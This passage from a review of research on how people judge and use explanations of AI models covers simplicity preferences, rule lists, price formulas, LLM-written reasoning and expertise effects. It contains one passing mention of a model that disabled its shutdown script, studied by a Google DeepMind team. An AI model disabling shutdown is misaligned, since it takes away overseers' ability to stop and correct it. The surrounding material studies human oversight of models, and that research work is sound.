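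Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that people use two opposing rules of thumb to judge explanations. People assume that a simpler explanation is more likely before considering the evidence, but that a more complex one fits the evidence better. To test this, the researchers described an elf with one disease that can cause two symptoms and another elf with two diseases that can cause one symptom each. One group of participants judged which kind of elf they would be more likely to meet at random, and another judged which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms. On average, the first group favoured the elf with one disease (−2.19 on a scale from −5 to 5, where negative numbers favour one disease), and the second group favoured the elf with two (1.41).

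Uncertainty should therefore weaken the simplicity preference, because it gives people more reason to worry about fit. In a second study, the average was −3.81 when diseases always caused their symptoms, and between −2.48 and −3.00 when they caused them less often. The researchers set the numbers so that both explanations fitted the symptoms about equally well, so the change came from uncertainty, not a better fit. They also found a weaker simplicity preference for social events than for physical ones, perhaps because people expect social events to have more causes.

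The second rule of thumb is less certain than the first. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) found that people thought a single disease was more likely than two to produce both symptoms. A follow-up reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to how the scenarios were worded. Johnson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people drew trends through scattered points. People chose curves more complex than the best predictors and thought complex curves fitted more closely even when they didn't. This is the overfitting that Wilkenfeld thinks compression prevents, so people can't rely on their preferences to avoid it.

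The preference for simple explanations also depends on how the causes are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment where 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They preferred the simple one most strongly when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as in the alien task. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect. When either of two causes was enough to produce one effect, people preferred the explanation that included both. Matched information about frequency and reliability weakened the preferences for simplicity and sometimes reversed the preference for complexity.

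The last arrangement resembles redundancy in a neural network, where either of two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Nobody in this experiment was judging a network, but the result suggests that readers may be quite willing to accept a circuit with a backup mechanism. Researchers who leave out the backup to make a circuit more appealing could make it less complete and less convincing.

### Explanations at a lower level

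A circuit explains a model's behaviour in terms of smaller parts, and people may like such explanations for reasons unrelated to their quality. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), 322 people judged explanations of psychological findings and found them more satisfying when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. They also preferred longer explanations, but length didn't account for the appeal of the neuroscience. When another 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly, they could generally pick the good ones.

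In *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, Ammerman reports that the same three researchers later looked at other sciences and found that people prefer descriptions with information from a more fundamental field, even when it isn't relevant to the finding. For example, irrelevant chemistry might make a biology explanation more appealing. If the effect extends to AI, naming a few neurons or attention heads could make an explanation more attractive without telling readers anything useful about the model.

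The evidence for this wider effect is now weaker. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce it. This doesn't rule out an effect for circuits, which none of these studies tested. A fair test would compare the real circuit with one that names irrelevant parts, as Guo and colleagues' reanalysis compared real heatmaps with random ones.

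### Preferences among explanations of AI models

In the 2025 workshop study *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, Sinha, Mickus and colleagues asked three people to compare explanations from 24 language models that had classified short texts as positive or negative. Each explanation gave every word a weight. For each pair, the raters chose which explanation put its weight on fewer words, which emphasised the words they would have noticed themselves, and which made more sense.

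The researchers also calculated how widely each explanation spread its weight, using

−Σ w log₂ w

where w is the share of the weight on each word. The result is 0 if all the weight is on one word and 2 if four words share it equally. A lower number means a simpler explanation.

Raters' judgments of an explanation's simplicity correlated only weakly with their judgments of how apt it was (.29) and whether it made sense (.27), partly because they often disagreed with each other about aptness and sense. Correlations between pairs of raters were .84 to .92 for simplicity, but only .21 to .35 for aptness. A standard correction for this disagreement would raise the .29 to about .4, which is still moderate. With three raters, the exact figures are imprecise, but they suggest that people can agree on which explanation is simpler without agreeing on which is better.

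In another test, on hate speech, explanations that concentrated their weight on fewer words tended to be closer to the words that people had marked as reasons for the classification. This is evidence that simple explanations can match human reasoning, but not that they match what the model computed. On all four datasets that the researchers used to compare models, the best model gave less simple explanations than the worst one, so choosing a model for its simple explanations could mean choosing a worse model. Sinha and colleagues advise against training explanations to be simple.

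People's preference for simplicity can be fairly weak, even when the simpler option is just as good. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people compared pairs of equally good solutions to the same problem. On each of three measures of complexity, they tended to choose the simpler solution, but the measures together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in choices. Choosing the simpler of two equally good solutions does no harm, whereas simplifying an explanation of a model can make it wrong by leaving something out.

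### When the preference is a sound guide

Simplicity is a good sign that an explanation is true when the possible causes are rare, independent and reliable, and nobody has measured how often they occur together. Suppose an AI model that summarises reports gives a wrong date and also omits the last paragraph. One fault could cause both mistakes, or two separate faults could cause one each. If each fault independently affects 5% of summaries, one fault is 19 times as likely as two, so it makes sense for an engineer to look for a single fault first.

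If each fault affects 60% of summaries, the two-fault explanation is one and a half times as likely as the single-fault explanation. Someone who ignores absent causes will still tend to look for a single fault, and may stop looking after finding it. *Evaluating Explanations* defends simplicity only when other things are equal, and here they aren't, because the single-fault explanation requires two common faults to be absent.

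Neural networks may often be closer to the second case, because many of their behaviours have redundant mechanisms, like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Training might also make mechanisms for the same task occur together more often than by chance. People who prefer a single mechanism because single causes are usually more likely are relying on experience with rare diseases and mechanical faults, and that experience may not apply to trained networks.

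Researchers can often measure how frequently two faults occur together, which Lombrozo's students had to guess. They can also use ablation to check whether a second mechanism takes over when they remove the first. Readers should see these results next to the explanation, before they decide whether they like it. Giving them only the frequency of each fault isn't enough, since most of Lombrozo's students favoured one disease until they learned how many aliens had both of the others. Recording the counts before settling on an explanation would also help, because Pacer and Lombrozo's participants remembered the evidence less accurately after committing to a simple explanation that the evidence didn't support.

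## Whether shorter explanations help people predict a model and catch its mistakes

People may like a short explanation without being able to use it, so some researchers have varied the length of explanations and tested how well people could use them. The early experiments used rule lists and price formulas that fit on one screen, and few later studies have isolated the effect of length as well. Short explanations save readers time and can make a model easier to predict, but there is much less evidence that they help people notice when the model is wrong.

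### Following a list of rules

Narayanan and colleagues, whose longer rule lists slowed people down but had much less effect on accuracy, also wanted to know which kind of complexity makes a list hardest to use. They recruited 600 people online to check recommendations of food or medicine for aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Some lists had more lines, or more terms in each line. Others repeated conditions across several lines or defined new concepts. For example, one line might define "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and a later line might use "windy" as a condition. In other versions, the researchers wrote out the full definition each time.

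In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), largely the same team, extended this work to three tasks. Participants followed the rules to choose a recommendation (simulation), checked a recommendation that the researchers supplied (verification), and worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer (the counterfactual task). The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

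The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer, first for food and then for medicine.

| Change to the rule list | 2018 experiments | 2019 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
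| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

New concepts slowed people down the most. In the 2019 experiments, going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. This comparison may slightly exaggerate the difference, because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. Repetition had no statistically significant effect in those experiments, although designers of rule lists often try to avoid it. The time added per line also differed about threefold between the two studies, so these figures are not constants.

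The last row doesn't fit the compression view well. Naming a repeated clause is a standard way to shorten a description, since one definition and a few short labels replace several long copies. But people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the researchers didn't name the concepts. Narayanan and colleagues compare these names to names for the nodes of a neural network, which suggests that a circuit with a dozen labelled parts could be slow to read even if the diagram is small. However, each question was about a new alien, so participants never had time to get used to a concept. A loan officer who uses the term "debt ratio" every day would probably understand the name faster than its definition.

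None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiments. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell slightly as lists got longer, but in the medicine version it rose with the number of new concepts, perhaps because harder lists made people concentrate. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded people who struggled with the practice questions. In pilot studies where people had to hurry, accuracy was much lower. So longer lists probably slow careful readers down and cause hurried readers to make more mistakes.

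The kind of question affected accuracy more than the length of the list did. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were roughly a fifth as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions. People who can apply a rule to a given case may still find it hard to say what would happen if the case were different.

As in 2018, people's ratings largely followed their response times. But Lage and colleagues warn that pay may partly explain the ratings, since online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

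These experiments test only whether people can follow an explanation. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and there was no separate model that the rules could describe wrongly. Participants also never had to judge whether the rules gave bad advice.

### Predicting apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both whether people could predict a model's output and whether they could catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. The model was a formula that adds a fixed amount for each feature. The short version used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot. The long version used these and six other features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance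 to the subway.

Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded price, with one exception. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the real prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. If m is the model's prediction, u_m the person's guess of it and u_a the person's own estimate of the price, the two main measures are

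simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

A low simulation error always means that the person predicted the model well, but whether a low deviation is good depends on the apartment. The model was usually more accurate than the participants, so they did best on ordinary apartments by staying close to its predictions. When the model badly mispriced an apartment, they needed to move away from its prediction.

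People who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error. People who saw the eight-feature formula had the highest, even higher than people who saw no formula, so the long formula seems to have made the model harder to predict. This is good evidence for the compression view, at least for simulation.

The short formula did not help people use the model better, though. Compared with people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, those who saw the short formula said they were more confident in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments. Both groups would have made better estimates on average by copying the model's prediction.

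The last two apartments tested whether people could catch mistakes. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, because it doesn't account for how many people could live there. Participants who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who didn't. The other, a real apartment, had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had no model estimated its price best, and people who saw a formula did worse than people who saw only the prediction.

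A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, to match typical American ones, gave nearly the same results.

Predicting a model and catching its mistakes are therefore different skills. People need their own idea of what the three-bathroom apartment is worth to see that the price is absurd, and they can't get that from the formula. Researchers who tested understanding only through simulation would have picked the two-feature formula as the best explanation, without finding out that it doesn't help people catch mistakes.

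### Did the formula overload people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think information overload is the most likely reason why seeing the formula made people worse at catching mistakes. If so, people who are busy with the formula's numbers don't notice that the apartment is odd.

Anchoring could also explain the results of the first two experiments. Participants made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. For the strange apartment, the model's prediction was far too high, and people who had seen the short formula guessed it accurately, so they had an inflated price in front of them. People who hadn't seen a formula often guessed below the model's prediction, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. Their lower guess may have pulled their final estimate towards a more sensible price.

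The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed what participants saw. They estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with a quantity called weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the revised one. If a person starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, the weight of advice is 0.5. It was about the same for the short visible formula and the long hidden one. This time, seeing a formula didn't make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. That fits the overload account, since people had already looked at each apartment without distraction, but it fits anchoring equally well, because the number now on the screen was their own first estimate.

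The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step. People who saw the formula were still worse at correcting the model, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a red message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved people's estimates, and among those who saw it, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

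Seeing the formula probably didn't make people trust the model more, since they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments.

If information overload made people miss the mistake, they should have missed it more often when the formula had more features. The eight-feature formula was the worst for predicting the model and for estimating ordinary prices, but the number of features made no clear difference to catching the mistake, and two numbers are hardly overwhelming. It seems more likely that any formula, short or long, distracts people from the apartment's details. Someone multiplying floor area by $1,000 may not stop to ask why a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The warning's success doesn't settle the question, because a warning would help whether people were overloaded, distracted by the formula or simply deferring to the model.

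Shortening the formula did not protect people from the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as warning people about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the model's workings until they ask to see them. They also say they found the strange apartments by looking at the formula and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. So the formula did help people who were looking for a fault to find one.

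These results come from one simple model and members of the public. The researchers also note that people who saw the two-feature formula knew six facts about each apartment that the model ignored, which may have made the model look crude.

### When more detail helps

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* that people can benefit from a lot of detail. They tested 199 people on a model that used fifteen attributes to sort applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants saw a "white-box" explanation, a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the decision. Some had an interactive version that let them change an applicant's attributes and see the effect on the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered twelve questions, such as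 which of two changes would help an applicant more.

| Explanation | Correct answers of 12 | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

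Interactive explanations raised scores by about two correct answers, and the bar chart raised them by about one. The most helpful explanation showed people the most information, which seems to contradict the poor results for the eight-feature price formula. The bar chart may have been easier to read than a formula because it showed the result of each multiplication. Participants could also take as long as they liked and earned a bonus for correct answers. The groups that scored highest spent the most time, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of interaction from that of extra study.

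The bar chart improved people's quiz scores but didn't make them feel they understood the model better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed people how complicated the model was. That would fit the lower ratings that Zemla and Corral's students gave to dismantled devices. None of the explanations changed how much people trusted the model. The quiz tested only whether people could predict the model, so we can't tell from it whether people who understood the model better would have been quicker to notice a bad admissions decision.

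Ma (2024) surveys such experiments in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* and concludes that a moderate amount of detail helps understanding most. Ma also describes two studies in which people did better after seeing a simple overview before the details. This advice is sensible, but it rests on a handful of studies of different systems, and Ma wrote the survey in 2022. Nobody could use it to decide whether a particular explanation should have five rules or fifteen. Ma also reports mixed results for interactive explanations, including a study in which they may have reinforced people's biases.

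A simple model isn't always easier to predict, either. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues asked people to predict the outputs of models that identify struggling students or estimate house values. People predicted black-box models at least as well as models of types that researchers usually consider interpretable, such as decision trees. Even though the decision tree diagram was accurate, participants who had to name the most important feature often chose the one at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

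### What readers add to an explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this kind of mistake directly. They showed 200 people four explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease. All four explanations were faithful, because the models were simple enough for the researchers to explain exactly. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that they could determine to be true or false from the explanation and one that they could not. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

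One explanation ranked the inputs by importance. It might show that glucose matters most to the model, but not whether higher glucose raises or lowers the predicted risk. Another, called a counterfactual, gave the smallest change that would move a patient from high to low risk, without showing which inputs mattered most. The three approximate figures in the table follow from the study's regression results.

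| Explanation | Correct on what it stated | Correct on what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of inputs | 68% | about 20% |
| Chart of how two inputs change the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The full model | 50% | about 27% |

Random guessing would get a third of the answers right, so for three of the explanations people did worse than chance on the questions the explanation left open. They may have avoided "cannot infer" partly because survey questions usually have an answer. But that habit should affect all four explanations, and people recognised the limits of the counterfactual explanation significantly better than those of the other three.

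Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to over-read, meaning that people draw conclusions the explanations don't support. Their evidence is mixed. The ranking and the chart were the easiest to understand, but people did not over-read them significantly more than the full model, which was one of the hardest. The researchers also had to write different statements for each explanation, and some statements may have been trickier than others. The evidence is clearer that people don't notice when they over-read. For the ranking and the full model, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't tell.

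This resembles the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, in which people turned explanations of single applicants into false rules about the whole model. Making an explanation more faithful wouldn't fix this, since these explanations contained no errors. Xuan and colleagues recommend adding a sentence on what the explanation leaves open, which might help, but they didn't test it.

### Catching errors in a language model's answers

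Most recent experiments use explanations written by language models. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of these explanations affects how well people catch errors. They gave 24 professionals fifteen answers to critical-thinking questions, each with step-by-step reasoning and a conclusion from ChatGPT. In seven answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion to a wrong one but kept the reasoning, so a careful reader could catch the error by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow.

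People seem to have accepted most of what they read. They recognised an estimated 25% of wrong answers as wrong when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium length and 31% when they were long. They accepted 71% to 81% of correct answers, and length made little difference.

This is the most direct test of how answer length affects error detection with a language model, but it is very small. The researchers sorted the answers into three groups by word count afterwards, so each group contained only two or three wrong answers, and one unusually easy question could have produced the result. The margins of error are wide (36–71% for medium answers and 17–49% for long ones). The longest answer had only 150 words. The study gives some reason to doubt that shorter is always better, but it can't show which length is best.

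Short explanations may have a weakness because people are bad at noticing what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in the written reasoning of AI models. People caught contradictions and invented facts at moderate to high rates but noticed omissions only 40% of the time. Omissions were also the most common errors in the reasoning of six real models that work with images and text. People who agreed with and trusted the reasoning more were, if anything, slightly worse at finding its errors (correlations of −0.29 to −0.45). Readers of a shortened explanation have to notice the same kind of gap, though a missing exception in a list of rules isn't quite the same as a missing step in an argument.

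Other studies compare people who get an explanation with people who get only the model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings on how explanations affect reliance as conflicting. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the model more, but on its wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones, so average accuracy didn't improve. With persuasive explanations, people also took longer to decide, and fewer did better than the model alone.

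*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations helped people greatly on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. People who saw the model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer and 55.5% for people who saw an expert's explanation. When the model was wrong, people who saw its explanation still answered correctly 47.5% of the time, more than any other group. They also rated their understanding highest, so their sense of understanding matched their performance, which is unusual.

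The difference may depend on whether readers can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text and spot one that fails. When a model predicts something about the world, a reader often has nothing to compare the explanation with. If this is right, a longer explanation helps when the extra text gives people something to check, and otherwise mainly makes the answer more persuasive. No study here tested this by varying both the length of explanations and whether readers could check them.

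Ratings alone would not distinguish the persuasive explanations from the LSAT explanations. Both could have produced the result in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), where explanations from a language model raised people's felt understanding of charts about an AI system's decisions by about half a standard deviation, and people who felt they understood more also trusted the system more.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

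Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much longer than a compressed explanation, but it is in ordinary language, so people can easily read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which parts of the reasoning text influenced later parts.

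The researchers used two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on fifteen simple maths problems that both solved correctly. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people the original text and asked them to pick, from four earlier sentences, the only one that had influenced a later sentence. Participants also saw what the later sentence would have become without that influence.

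In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and a later sentence the model writes gives the length of each sprint. The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The model would have written the same thing without the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres, which is the one most readers would probably point to.

On 50 such questions, people chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

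This result depends on what counts as influence. The problem itself also states the length of the sprints, so the model could still read it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Deleting one sentence at a time can't reveal a dependence on a fact that appears twice, just as removing one attention head can't reveal a backup. A change in the next sentence also may not change the final answer. So readers may have been right about which facts the answer needed and wrong about what led the model to write a particular sentence. Levy and colleagues recommend investigating reasoning text rather than accepting it as an explanation. The Google DeepMind team did this with the model that disabled its shutdown script.

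People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also found written reasoning too long and repetitive, and some couldn't trace how the conclusions followed from the premises, especially where the model had corrected itself. A shorter, better organised version can help. *ReTrace* (2025) turned reasoning into diagrams that group it into phases, and people who used them wrote better summaries of the model's strategy than people who read the raw text, with median scores of 1.5 and 1 on a three-point scale. Their estimates of how much of the reasoning the model had spent checking its work were typically off by 0.3 percentage points instead of 14.6, presumably because the diagrams displayed the proportions. The diagrams made the text easier to understand, but even a good summary of the text won't accurately describe what the model computed if the text itself doesn't.

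## How experts and novices differ in what they can use

An explanation that helps people on average can still be wrong for many of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested price formulas on members of the public, while the people who read circuits are mostly the researchers who found them. What suits one group may not suit the other. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) complain that most proposed systems for explaining AI give everyone the same explanation, although researchers have argued since the 1980s for adapting explanations to the user. Whether adapting them is worth the effort depends on how much a reader's knowledge changes what they can take in. Most of the evidence comes from chess, physics and technical training.

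### Chess positions and chunks

Chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but they remember a briefly seen position far better. To find out why, Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each and had them rebuild each one from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed roughly 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

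Chase and Simon attribute the master's advantage to chunking, which means storing a familiar pattern as a single unit, rather than simply to a better memory. Short-term memory holds only a few items, but an item can be a label for a pattern the player already has in long-term memory. A master can remember a castled king behind its pawns as one item, whereas a beginner has to remember where each piece stands.

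Chase and Simon timed the pauses between players' placements of pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. When players copied a position they could still see, they rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces unless they were looking back at the original, so the researchers treated longer pauses as chunk boundaries. In the memory task, pieces placed in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand side by side, or share a colour or type. Pieces separated by a long pause were related only slightly more often than by chance. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds, such as pawn chains.

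By the usual estimate, chess masters know about 50,000 chunks, so picking one takes log₂(50,000), or about 16 bits. Listing five pieces separately means choosing each from 12 kinds and 64 squares, which takes 5 × log₂(12 × 64), or about 48 bits. By this rough calculation, a master can describe five pieces that form a chunk with a third as many bits, but learning the chunks takes years of practice.

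Chase and Simon expected the master to remember about as many chunks as the other players, only larger ones. The master's first chunk was larger (3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner), but the master also remembered more chunks, 7.7 compared with 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggest that the master may have grouped chunks into bigger patterns, or worked out some pieces from general knowledge of the game. They tested only one player at each level, and later experiments point to fewer and much larger chunks, some with as many as 15 pieces. Sala and Gobet (2016) also report that experts keep some advantage even on random material.

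For explanations of AI, the most important feature of this skill is how specific it is. Chess masters remember a position less well when it is mirrored, which suggests that they store patterns on particular squares. Someone who has spent a year studying the circuits of one language model may likewise have learned patterns that are of limited use for the next one, though nobody has run the equivalent experiment.

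### How physicists and students sort problems

Experts also notice different things than novices do. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that mentioned the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems that looked different but required the same law, such as conservation of energy. They also took 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates, presumably because they had to work out which law applied.

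The researchers then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately, including two that differed only in the question at the end. One novice sorted entirely by appearances, and put two problems under energy because their stories mentioned it, although both are solved with conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one of the problems by the law the researchers had in mind. A fourth-year student was in between, and separated force problems with springs from those without.

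When eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, the experts nearly always chose words that the novices also circled. The experts inferred more from those words. Two physicists who described their approach to each problem mentioned conditions such as "no external forces", which they often had to work out from details in the text. One of them had usually thought of a possible law after reading a fifth of the problem.

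Chi and colleagues also showed two experts and two novices a series of labels and gave them three minutes to say everything they could about problems of each kind. For "inclined plane", one novice talked at length about the angle, the block's mass and height, and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert began with the laws that might apply and the conditions for using each, then listed much the same physical details. The novice knew a lot about inclined planes, but the label didn't bring to mind a way to solve problems about them.

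These samples are tiny, and the difference isn't absolute. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts judged problems mainly by their underlying principle but did clearly worse when problems looked alike. An expert in neural networks could similarly misjudge two circuits whose diagrams look alike.

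### One circuit label and two readers

Suppose a company uses a language model to suggest account codes for invoices, and a researcher explains the suggestions with a diagram. One arrow runs from the supplier's name to a box labelled "induction head", and another runs from the box to the account code.

A specialist recognizes "induction head" as the name of a known pattern. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. If the text contains "Harlow 6120" and then "Harlow" again, the head makes 6120 more likely to follow. The specialist can also infer things the diagram doesn't show. If someone entered the wrong code on Harlow's last invoice, the model will probably repeat it. A new supplier has no earlier code to copy, so the diagram doesn't explain what the model does in that case. The head depends on an earlier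 part of the network that records which word came before each position, so ablating that part should stop the copying.

A newcomer can't work out how the model chooses invoice codes from the unfamiliar term "induction head". They could learn to say that "the induction head does the codes" and seem to understand, without being able to predict which code the model will give. A longer explanation would help them more: "The model finds this supplier's last invoice in the text and repeats that invoice's code, even if the code was wrong. This doesn't explain how the model chooses codes for new suppliers."

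The two-word label is better for the specialist, who gains nothing from the extra sentences. Neither the label nor the longer version is the shortest accurate explanation for everyone. Unfamiliarity may also explain why named conditions slowed down Lage and colleagues' participants, who had no time to learn to treat each name as a single chunk.

### When extra detail gets in the way

Research on teaching suggests that a longer explanation can make experts do worse, not just take them a few more seconds to read, so researchers may not be able to write for novices and let experts skim. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews dozens of comparisons that show the expertise reversal effect, in which a method that helps beginners stops helping people who know more, or makes them do worse.

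Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught trainees about electrical wiring diagrams, using some diagrams with written explanations and others with no text. At first, trainees who had the text scored 1.89 standard deviations higher on a test of finding faults. If scores followed a bell curve, the average trainee with the text did better than about 97% of those without it. After intensive training, trainees with the diagram alone scored 0.88 standard deviations higher, so the average trainee without the text did better than about 81% of those with it. Results on a test of operation and troubleshooting also reversed, from 1.67 standard deviations in favour of the text to 0.44 against it. By this stage the trainees also found the plain diagrams easier to process.

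Kalyuga's explanation is that beginners need outside guidance because they have no stored patterns to guide them. People who have such patterns don't need the guidance but find it hard to ignore, so they spend effort matching what they read with what they already know. McNamara and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 1996. They found that adding explanations to a science text helped readers who knew little, whereas readers who knew more did better with the sparser version. They thought the gaps made knowledgeable readers think harder. If experts are overloaded, a designer should cut the text, but if they benefit from filling gaps, it might be better to ask them questions. Kalyuga points out that experts in similar experiments reported less mental effort with the shorter versions, which fits the overload explanation better.

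Two results from these studies favour longer explanations even for experts. In the science-text study, both groups did better with the fuller version on questions about what the text itself said. In a simulation of how gases behave, which Kalyuga also describes, adding pictures to the symbols hindered knowledgeable students only when the material was simple. When students had to follow temperature, pressure and volume at once, the pictures helped everyone. A large circuit may be hard enough that specialists also benefit from a longer explanation.

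The effect can also be small. In *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006) taught 185 engineering students to calculate resistance in electrical circuits. They used a test given a week earlier to divide the students into low- and high-knowledge groups. Some students saw a solved example before each practice problem, others tried the problem first, and a third group saw examples with more and more steps left to fill in. Everyone then took a two-part test, with each part marked out of 12. One part had problems like those they had practised, and the other had problems that needed the same laws in a different order.

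| What came first | Familiar problems, low / high knowledge | New kinds of problem, low / high knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Solved example | 11.5 / 11.3 | 5.6 / 9.2 |
| Practice problem | 10.8 / 11.8 | 5.1 / 8.6 |
| Partly solved examples | 10.9 / 11.7 | 3.7 / 8.0 |

On familiar problems, students who knew less did best when they saw an example first, and students who knew more did best when they tried the problem first. But the differences were less than one point, and most students were close to full marks. This pattern did not appear on new kinds of problem, where the order of teaching made no significant difference and students who knew more scored nearly four points higher on average. The unusual failures that an overseer most needs to catch are probably more like the new problems, so what readers already know may matter more than the format of the explanation.

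The effect also appears outside technical diagrams. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a study in which line-by-line notes on Shakespeare helped novices but hindered experts. However, all these studies measured learning, not how well people oversee a machine.

If the same thing happens with explanations of AI, an experiment's result could depend on whom the researchers recruit. Suppose a detailed explanation raises newcomers' accuracy in predicting a model's behavior from 60% to 75% but lowers specialists' accuracy from 90% to 85%. Average accuracy would rise by 11 percentage points in a study where 80% of participants are newcomers and fall by 1 point in a study where 80% are specialists. The two teams would recommend different explanations even though both measured correctly.

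### Experts who overrate their own explanations

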